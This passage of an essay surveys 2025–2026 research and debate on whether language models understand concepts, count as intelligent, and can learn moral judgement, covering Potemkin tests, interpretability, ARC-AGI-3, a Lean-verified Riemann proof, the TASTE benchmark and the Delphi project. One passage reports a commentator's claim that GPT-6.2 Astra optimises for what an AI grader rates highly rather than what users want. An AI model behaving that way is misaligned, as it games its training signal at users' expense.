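- When they had to edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one, 40% were wrong.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show how unusual the models' errors are. The post also criticises the doubled scores for making the errors look larger. The study took its examples of psychological bias from 40 Reddit posts labelled by experts, but whether someone in an argument is showing a bias can be a matter of opinion.

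The objection about students seems right, since humans can also fail to apply what they know. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some people with certain clinical conditions can identify what others believe but fail to use those beliefs to predict behaviour. But the LessWrong post concedes that people would probably do better than the models. Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether a harder exam, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, would solve the problem. It only modestly improved how well success predicted the models' later answers.

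Their test of self-contradiction avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need experts to label the examples. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, did so in under 2%.

Reasoning had not solved the problem, however. In a broader version of the test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. They disagreed with the expected grade in 31% of cases overall, and o3-mini did so in 33%. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer.

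### Shortcuts and newer models

Language models can also fail when a plausible answer competes with what a sentence says. In "The dog the cat chased ran away", the cat did the chasing, but someone relying on what usually happens would say the dog did. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with increasingly complex structures. At the third level of complexity, Claude answered 84% of the easy questions correctly when the sentence described something plausible, but only 67% when it didn't. When Claude worked through the problem first, its score on hard questions about plausible sentences at the sixth level rose from 18% to 59%.

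All seven models in the main Potemkin experiment date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the leading models of late 2026. Related tests from 2026 suggest that the gap between knowing and applying remains, but they also used models that are no longer the strongest. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* found that models often identified a person's mental state but failed to use it correctly, although the gap was small or reversed on some tests.

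*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models in a game where competing firms choose their locations. Over 135 decisions, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy 37 times but carried it out only once. The newer GPT-5-mini described it about as often, 36 times, but carried it out 20 times. This is a hint of progress, but two models and one kind of game are too few to establish a trend.

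### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose grading understanding by the mechanism that produces an answer. They distinguish three grades, each connecting more than the one before.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they increased the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

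*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts in ways that reflect how the world happens to be, and it can keep track of changes. Claude's links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin reflect fixed facts. The Othello network is another example, and it also tracks changes by updating its representation of the board after every move.

*Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with a procedure that generates them. The clearest case is the small network that learned clock-style arithmetic. It treated each number as a turn around a circle with 113 positions. To add 55 and 71, it turned 55 steps and then 71 more, which makes one full turn plus 13 steps, so the answer is 13. On a single circle, the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 score cos(360°/113), or 99.8% of the maximum. The network therefore combined circles turning at five different speeds, and only the correct answer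 scored highly on all of them.

Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 is harder to place because it combines an estimate with a memorised table instead of applying a single principle. But Claude had not simply stored the answer to this sum. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped it predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes began around 1960, so the year was 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Since the feature works in such different settings, it is part of a general procedure, and Claude's addition seems to have reached the third grade at least in part.

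The Potemkin failures can't be graded, because Mancoridis and colleagues tested answers and didn't trace mechanisms. A correct definition could come from memorised text or from a real connection between concepts, and a wrong example doesn't prove that the connection is missing. Beckmann and Queloz describe models that have a mechanism for checking whether an argument is logically valid, but still reject some valid arguments because other mechanisms respond to the implausible premises. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone, so they think even a long record of correct answers doesn't justify the trust we would give a person with the same record.

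People use shortcuts too, so the mixture alone doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. But it means evidence from one task can't settle what happens in another. Learning to predict patterns can produce an internal model, as in the Othello network, or a general procedure, as in the clock-arithmetic network. We can't tell from either result whether a chatbot is relying on a shortcut when someone asks it to settle a family quarrel.

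None of these grades requires consciousness. The Othello network keeps an accurate record of the board with eight layers of simple units, and hardly anyone would suppose it is aware of the game. Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson, two of the researchers behind the addition study, told Scientific American that they weren't convinced Claude had shown genuine consciousness. Batson thinks no conversation with the model could settle the question. Tracing its features can't settle it either until someone can say which mechanism would make a system conscious.

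## The 2026 dispute over whether language models are intelligent

In February 2026 four academics from the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that people can see that language models are intelligent without looking inside them. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) titled their article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* and answered that the evidence is clear. The group includes a philosopher, a computer scientist and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the San Diego Turing tests).

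### The inference from behaviour

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires breadth, meaning ability in many fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those fields. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either.

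Their main argument is that we should judge intelligence in machines by the same standard we use for each other. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they observe that we don't "peer inside their heads to verify understanding" when we assess other people, but infer it from what people say and which problems they solve. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates.

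In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. At the first, a system holds an adequate conversation, as the models that passed the Turing test did. At the second, it performs at gold-medal level in olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans make. Chen and colleagues argued that the leading models had already reached the second level, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

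### Parrots, bodies and goals

Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on truly new problems. Mathematical work in 2026 has tested the prediction that they fail on such problems.

A related objection is that language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. This requirement is too weak, because Block's enormous store of conversations could also include answers to "what if" questions. The Othello experiment supports their conclusion better, because the researchers changed the network's internal board and saw its predicted moves change.

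Chen and colleagues answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by arguing that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Will Conner replied that Hawking did have a body, and that the serious form of the objection is about learning from feedback, which limbs merely help to provide. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias when a critic includes tasks that involve movement. The alien example shows that something can be intelligent without a body, but not that a system without one can do almost everything on a list drawn up from human abilities.

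They also accept that language models don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Conner objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Whether an oracle counts then depends on how much we take "general" to require. Someone who never starts anything but solves every problem brought to her is surely intelligent, though we might not want her in a job that requires initiative, such as running a hospital.

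### Only one black box

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) denies that people and language models are comparable black boxes that we can judge by their outputs. We got the concept of intelligence from human beings, and we don't yet fully know how their minds work, so we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation of what they do. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without reference to intelligence. To establish that a machine is intelligent, he would want evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain what it does.

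The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point more persuasively at Daily Nous. In a grocery store, he can tell at a glance whether something is fruit, but a glance would no longer be enough if he learned that many people had spent a lot of time making things that look like fruit. Likewise, we should use what we know about a machine's origins when we interpret its behaviour. As argued earlier with the 1,000 imagined systems, a convincing performance is weaker evidence when a system has been trained to imitate.

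Maudlin's argument gives a reason to look more closely at the fruit. Vannacci goes further and claims that we already know what we would find, which is harder to defend. Token prediction describes the task that developers set the network, but not how the network does it. The Othello network also only predicted moves, yet a full explanation of its success has to include the board it kept track of. Similarly, explaining people's ability to reason by natural selection doesn't show that they don't reason. Another problem is that no machine could pass Vannacci's test, because a working computer's mechanism always explains its output. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail the test too, unless we exempted them for being the original example.

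### Real gold and stage magic

The philosopher Feser (2026) makes two complaints in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. One is that the definition used by Chen and colleagues doesn't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation of it. A miner who defines gold as "a yellow metal" can't use that definition to prove he hasn't found pyrite. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. In his view, skill at mathematics or language follows from this ability but isn't the same thing.

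Feser's other objection is that we already know computers aren't intelligent. He compares them to a conjuror's show. However astonishing the show is, we know it isn't magic, because sleight of hand can only produce the appearance of magic. Following Searle, he argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so more data and better algorithms only make the simulation more convincing.

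The complaint about the definition is fair. A list of tasks specifies what a system can do, and people who disagree about whether it is mimicking intelligence will still disagree after it has done them all. The conjuring analogy is weaker. When a conjuror saws a woman in half, the audience could discover the trick by inspecting the box and finding her in one piece, but inspecting a valid proof only confirms that it is a proof, whatever produced it. Feser can still say that the machine didn't grasp what the proof means, but then his claim is about conscious grasp, and no achievement could count against it. One reader of his post rightly asked him to name something that a computer will never be able to do because it lacks intelligence.

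### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given the learner's prior knowledge and experience, rather than as the ability to do a list of tasks. Suppose two students reach the same mark in Spanish, one after 100 hours of study and the other after 1,000. They are equally good at Spanish, but the first has shown more intelligence by this definition, provided she didn't start with an advantage such as already speaking Italian.

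This is a serious challenge to Chen and colleagues, because a developer can make a model more skilled by training it on more data. They reply that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed one year. That is true of chess, but if both masters took up an unfamiliar game, most of us would bet on the faster learner, and general intelligence is supposed to cover unfamiliar games.

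The latest ARC test, ARC-AGI-3, uses games that players must work out by playing them, so it also bears on Conner's point about feedback. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, quotes the organisers' results in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September, or 99% with different software connecting it to the games, and it surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November. *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the newer model needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on 25 public games.

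Measured by the number of actions, the model learned these games more efficiently than people do. The comparison is less clear under Chollet's full definition, which also counts prior experience, because the model had trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Marcus denies that the ARC results prove general intelligence and says the key question is how robust the ability is. But he welcomes the organisers' finding that Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each game, including details such as the current level and the lengths of the moving parts. Astra therefore had a model of each game in a form that people can read.

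### What the mathematics of 2026 rules out

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function (the inputs for which it equals zero) all lie on one line, apart from a well-understood set. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that its 17 million lines exceed all the Lean code people have ever written.

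A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches the Riemann hypothesis as experts had stated it beforehand, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks for *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

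In May, an internal OpenAI model had already disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős, The Decoder reported. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, one for each side. He conjectured that for large sets the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's disproof.

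These results rule out stored answers, because there was no proof or disproof to store. A model that repeated what people had written about Erdős's problem would have repeated his conjecture, which was wrong. Surface shortcuts are not a plausible explanation either, because they can produce text that looks like a proof, but the checkers would reject it at the first false step. A model also could not produce these results by guessing and letting the checker remove the mistakes. A checker detects invalid steps, but most valid steps don't lead to a proof, and it can't identify the useful ones.

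The models may still be pattern matching in the broad sense, since they learned their methods from past examples. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued that language models only interpolate, or fill gaps between things they have seen, but added that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another replied that with data as varied as language, almost any response to something new counts as going beyond the examples. The Riemann proof uses published theorems, as human mathematicians' proofs do. Combining known results in a new way is not a defect, even if it counts as pattern matching.

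A model that reasons well about prime numbers may still use shortcuts elsewhere, and a valid proof is not evidence that anything was conscious of its meaning. Alpöge also worked on the Riemann proof, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

For Chen and colleagues, the proof is evidence at their third level, which they had not claimed for the models in February. However, it concerns depth in one field, and their definition also requires breadth. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The case that language models are intelligent now seems strong, at least in the sense of combining competent use with general procedures, but it is still an open question whether they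 can do almost every cognitive task that people can.

### Why a proof can train a model and a verdict can't

Developers can reward a model whenever a checker accepts its proof. Nobody has to read the attempts, and elegant writing doesn't help a false proof pass. The checker can also verify a proof that people don't yet understand. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, the computer checks were already complete, but Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

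If a model recommends which patient should get the last intensive-care bed, a program could check the arithmetic or notice that the recommendation contradicts an earlier one, but it couldn't check the choice itself. Training on such questions therefore reinforces whatever answers human raters or a grading model rate highly. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, thinks this effect is visible in GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he says it has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

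A commenter at Leiter Reports observed that language models learn law from courts' written decisions, which often leave out the reasons that decided the case. Moral arguments in print probably have the same gap, since people tend to publish their better reasons.

### A test of research judgement

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) designed *TASTE* to test whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a skill with no automatic checker. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

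Even the experts found this hard. Before discussion, their preferences between proposals for the same question matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to chance. Baig and colleagues therefore limited the test to the 92 pairs on which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time.

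The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With 92 pairs, the standard error for guessing is about 5.2 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only about two standard errors above chance. The full paper, *TASTE*, reports that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so part of the gap may be easy to close.

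Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of carrying out tasks. Choosing an approach to a mathematical problem also requires judgement about what is promising, and models evidently have some of that judgement. This may be because training on checkable problems rewards good choices of direction, which lead to accepted proofs, while a model that prefers the worse of two safety proposals gets no such correction.

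This evidence has limits. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures only agreement with experts, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. It covers research rather than morality. Models might do better on moral questions because people have written far more about them, or worse because moral judgements have no clear success or failure, as research projects eventually do.

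### Does intelligence bring good values?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that facts about how the world is cannot establish how it ought to be without some added value or goal. The choice between the two patients illustrates this. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong applied a similar idea to machines in developing the orthogonality thesis. In Armstrong's words, "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He illustrated this by asking how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

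In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants. People who read that an AI was highly intelligent, or had become so, generally expected it to be more moral. One study defined intelligence only as effectiveness in reaching whatever goals the agent has, and participants still expected a more intelligent agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The expected increase was about twice as large for an AI as for a human (1.07 standard deviations against 0.56).

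The participants' conclusion may be roughly right about today's products. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together. Myers and Everett attribute the correlation largely to deliberate safety training. If that is correct, trusting a model because it is clever will be a mistake when a developer has skipped the training or someone has removed it.

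The opposing view has a long history. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant based morality on reason. Some moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, add that recognising such a fact motivates a rational agent to act on it. On these views, a more intelligent machine would be more likely to find the moral truth and follow it.

Part of this argument is convincing even to someone who rejects moral realism. Better reasoning helps people find contradictions, predict who will be hurt, and notice when a rule has consequences its supporters would hate. A doctor who thinks more clearly about the two patients will make fewer such mistakes. But if she starts from the premise that old people matter less, she can reason flawlessly from it, and intelligence will only make her act on it more consistently. It is also doubtful that knowing what is moral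 leads people to care about it. Myers and Everett point to psychopaths who understand moral norms well but feel no pull to follow them.

Suppose moral realists are right and a very intelligent machine discovers a moral truth that surprises us. It might tell us to stop counting years of life when we allocate hospital beds. We could ask for its reasons and argue with them, and we would have to decide whether it had understood something we had missed or had made a mistake. But we couldn't confirm its claim the way the Lean community confirmed a proof in November, which took one day even though hardly anyone had read the proof.

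## Delphi, a program trained to predict moral verdicts

No program can check a moral verdict the way Lean checks a proof, so anyone training a machine on moral verdicts has to collect them from people. Delphi is probably the purest attempt to do this. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. A user typed a description such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a short verdict ("it's bad") without reasons. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the full study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

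Delphi came out a year before ChatGPT, and people now take moral questions to general-purpose chatbots, which get their values from post-training. Most of the objections to learning morality from examples also apply to these chatbots, although Delphi's error rates don't.

### Where the verdicts came from

The researchers trained Delphi on 1.7 million examples, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 1.45 million of them derive from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a dataset that contains 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a set of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Paid online workers wrote rules of thumb for these situations, as if explaining good conduct to a five-year-old. One rule was "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers also rated the actions as good or bad and estimated how many people would agree.

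The figure of 1.7 million overstates how much human judgement went into Delphi. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, and the researchers made about five examples from each by rephrasing it as a question, adding details or reversing the verdict. Only 137 workers contributed to *Social Chemistry 101*. Of these, 89% described themselves as white, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States.

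Delphi's answers reflected this group. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi adapted versions of psychologists' questionnaires about morality. Its answers gave most weight to care and fairness and least to loyalty, which was roughly what the researchers had expected from young, English-speaking North Americans. Delphi also endorsed every scenario that treated everyone's welfare as equally important, and none that allowed harming someone for the greater good.

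### How accurately Delphi predicted them

The researchers started with a version of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, that some of them had helped train further on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days. Each example paired a situation with a label (good, bad, or up to the individual) and a phrase such as "it's rude". Delphi also learned to accept or reject moral statements.

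Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on examples it hadn't seen, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. The detailed results in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) show that the first two figures measure different things. Delphi's 92.8% is the share of its answers that human raters found plausible, while GPT-3's 60.2% is the share of its choices that matched a two-way label, such as acceptable or bad. The last two columns of this table average the results for descriptions and for yes-or-no statements:

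| System | Matched the exact label (three options) | Matched the two-way label | Plausible to human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples | 49.9% | 75.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-3 without examples | 41.7% | 60.2% | – |
| Always the commonest label | 40.6% | 58.1% | – |

Delphi was better on every measure, but it had trained on more than a million examples from the same source as the test, while GPT-4 was given none. Thirty examples raised GPT-3's two-way score by 15 points, so part of its difficulty was probably with the form of the task. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on only a thousandth of the data, about 1,400 examples, so the network had probably already learned many of the relevant patterns from ordinary text.

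Delphi also adjusted its verdicts when the researchers added context. It rated "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. A program that condemned every description containing "killing" could not have made these distinctions. On 259 situations written to test this ability, Delphi scored 88.7%, while GPT-3's best score was 75.4%.

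### Verdicts that changed with the wording

Other changes of wording showed that Delphi relied on shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues report that it called practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 "okay" but at 12:30 "rude". Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but doing it "if others don't see it" was "okay". Genocide was wrong, but became "okay" when the words "if it creates jobs" were added. Jiang and colleagues suggest that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions could flip a verdict. The drum verdicts are a failure of stability, and the genocide verdict is also a failure of validity, because creating jobs does not excuse genocide.

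To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people into 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases overall, and in 6.1% of those about social and economic groups, such as poor or homeless people. It had no failures for gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people "should have" each right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original failures may therefore not have been prejudice, since "have the right" can also describe the world as it is, in which many poor people are denied their rights.

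Users found more examples. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022) reported that Delphi called it "okay" to tell a Christian that God does not exist, but "wrong" to tell a Muslim the same. The team updated the demonstration to block racist and sexist verdicts. It also trained a new version, Delphi+, on corrected answers to 78,131 of the public's queries, which reduced the failures on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Researchers have since run rewording tests on much newer models.

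### What a single label leaves out

Suppose ten annotators read about a woman who refuses to pay for her brother's degree. Six find her refusal acceptable and four don't. If the label is set by majority vote, it is "acceptable", and a model that predicts it gets full marks, just as it would if all ten had found the refusal acceptable.

| Annotators who find it acceptable | Label | Answer of a perfect predictor | Accuracy | Gap from the human split |
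|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Acceptable | Acceptable | 100% | 0 |
| 6 of 10 | Acceptable | Acceptable | 100% | 0.4 |
| 4 of 10 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | 100% | 0.4 |

The gap is the difference between the share of people who find the action acceptable and the share of the model's answers that call it acceptable. In the second row, these shares are 0.6 and 1. A model can therefore be perfectly accurate even when its answers don't reflect the four in ten people who disagree.

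A small panel may also miss the majority view. Delphi's human evaluation used the majority vote of three raters. If 60% of the population finds an action acceptable, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters find it unacceptable is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352,

so about a third of such panels would record the minority's verdict.

The training data usually contained even less information about disagreement. Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 sets of ratings for 292,000 rules, so most rules had a rating from only one worker. Some rules had more, including 400 labelled by 50 workers each, which *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) later used. The workers' estimates of how many people would agree could also have helped, but the researchers didn't use them to train Delphi.

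### An opinion poll or a moral authority?

A month after Delphi's release, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that better data could not fix the project.

They object first that Delphi turns descriptions into prescriptions. Its makers called it a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. But a user who asks about an action and reads "it's wrong" receives a moral verdict rather than a finding about what American crowdworkers believe. Some verdicts weren't even about morality, as when Delphi gave what amounts to medical advice by calling it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy.

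Talat and colleagues also reject averaging people's moral opinions. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. This worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. Talat and colleagues think treating morality the same way is a category error, and point out that prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe. They call a moral standard derived from existing opinions "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to argue back.

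Their last complaint is that Delphi's verdicts seem to have the authority of public opinion, though nobody has to answer for them. A crowdworker can be asked to defend a judgement, but Delphi recombines thousands of judgements into new ones that perhaps no individual holds. This matters more if people find machines' moral reasoning persuasive, which other researchers have tested.

Jiang and colleagues reply that one can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has published people's moral views since 1981, and readers don't treat its results as moral instructions. They add that Delphi is for research and should not advise people. The demonstration carried a notice that its answers were extrapolated from a survey of US crowdworkers.

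Unlike survey results, Delphi's verdicts did not show who had answered or how they were divided. The comparison with a survey would be convincing if Delphi had answered "about 60% of these workers would call this rude". The researchers also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for a program that writes stories. Its predictions then served as a standard for what that program should write, however the researchers describe them.

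### Rawls and the case for explicit principles

Jiang and colleagues base their method on a 1951 proposal by the American philosopher John Rawls to collect people's judgements about particular cases and look for general principles that would explain them. Rawls never carried this out, and Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a way to do it on a large scale. However, Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent people, which is a high standard for paid workers writing up to five rules for a one-line situation.

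By 1971 Rawls held that ethics must "work from both ends". Sometimes we revise a principle because it gives a terrible answer in a particular case, and sometimes we give up a common judgement because it violates a principle of justice. Philosophers call the result of this process reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues use it to answer another of Talat and colleagues' objections, that contradictory judgements can't produce a consistent moral system. They argue that moral philosophy routinely starts from conflicting intuitions and that its task is to resolve the conflicts. That seems right, but they acknowledge that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts this way.

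They therefore want to combine learned judgements with explicit principles, and built a trial version called Delphi-Hybrid:

1. The system splits a description into parts and paraphrases it, and Delphi gives a verdict on each version.
2. Ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", produce further verdicts.
3. The system marks pairs of verdicts that contradict each other.
4. A solver looks for the set that keeps as many verdicts as possible with as few contradictions as possible. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides.

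For "mass genocide for greater good", the final verdict was negative, even though the verdict on achieving a greater good was positive. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the public, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Its users can also see which rule contributed to a verdict and dispute it. But the rules don't come from the data, so someone has to choose them. Jiang and colleagues say that using Gert's rules doesn't mean they endorse his theory.

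### Can predicting judgements amount to judging?

Hume's point that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be applies directly to Delphi. To get from its data to a moral conclusion, one has to argue:

1. Most of the annotators judge that this action is wrong.
2. Whatever most of the annotators judge wrong is wrong.
3. So this action is wrong.

A program that predicted people's moral verdicts perfectly could still be wrong about morality, because the verdicts themselves can be wrong. If researchers had collected a Norm Bank from white citizens of a slave state in 1850, a program could have scored 92.8% on it while approving of slavery, and nothing in the score would have shown the error.

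A more modest second step would be to treat a majority's judgement as evidence of what is right. Jiang and colleagues note that people who believe in objective moral truths could compare this to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where the average guess is often better than a single one. But averaging only cancels errors in different directions. If everyone sees the jar through a magnifying glass, the average will be too high however many people guess, and a shared prejudice skews moral judgements in the same way. Majority opinion may therefore be good evidence about torturing cats but poor evidence about how to treat a group that the majority despises.

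Defenders of learning from examples can reply that people also begin this way. Children learn from adults that hitting is wrong, long before they can explain why, and they still become able to make moral judgements.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the origin of Delphi's verdicts settles the matter. But people can also use some of what they have learned to criticize the rest. Someone brought up to believe that cruelty is wrong and that slavery is acceptable can notice the conflict and reject slavery. Delphi's training had no such step. If the annotators held both beliefs, a program that resolved the conflict would score lower for disagreeing with them.

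Newer language models have an advantage over Delphi because they can compare two of their own verdicts, state the reasons for each and revise one. Learning to predict can also produce more than imitation. The Othello network developed an internal representation of the board because this helped it predict moves, and a network that predicts thoughtful people's verdicts might learn to weigh harm, consent and fairness much as they do. Prediction could teach a machine many of the skills that judging requires, but it gives the machine no reason to disagree with the people it learned from when they are wrong. Post-training may even discourage such disagreement if the raters share the mistake.

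### Training for a spread of values

Some researchers now want models to reproduce the range of people's views instead of one verdict. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "distributional pluralism" for roughly matching a model's responses to the distribution of views in a population. Ordinary post-training tends to hinder this. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) cites evidence that training with a single reward model makes answers more uniform.

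In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' verdicts are from the distribution of human verdicts. They took 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users say whether the person who posted was in the wrong, and kept all 51,776 individual verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. A model rewrote the posts so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts on it, and calculated the gap as in the example of the ten annotators.

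The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. The models' verdicts were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed, but the gap for GPT models rose to about 0.34 on the most divisive dilemmas. A model that always gave the same verdict on an evenly split dilemma would have a gap of 0.5, so these models varied their answers, though much less than people. They also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values the models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. These models are no longer the latest, and Reddit users don't represent the public.

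Russo and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap by prompting. They counted which values people mentioned for each kind of dilemma and drew a different set for each prompt, so that one answer might stress honesty and the next family harmony. This improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%. Few researchers have tried to match a measured distribution of values, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). One earlier method combined models of different communities, weighted by each community's share of the population, but this required assuming that every model represented its community well. The 2026 paper uses data on how people answered each question.

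A model that matches the distribution of people's moral judgements can report a 6–4 split, which is better than hiding the minority view, but it can't determine which side is right. An accurate model of opinion in a slave state in 1850 would have shown that some people opposed slavery, but not that they were right to oppose it.

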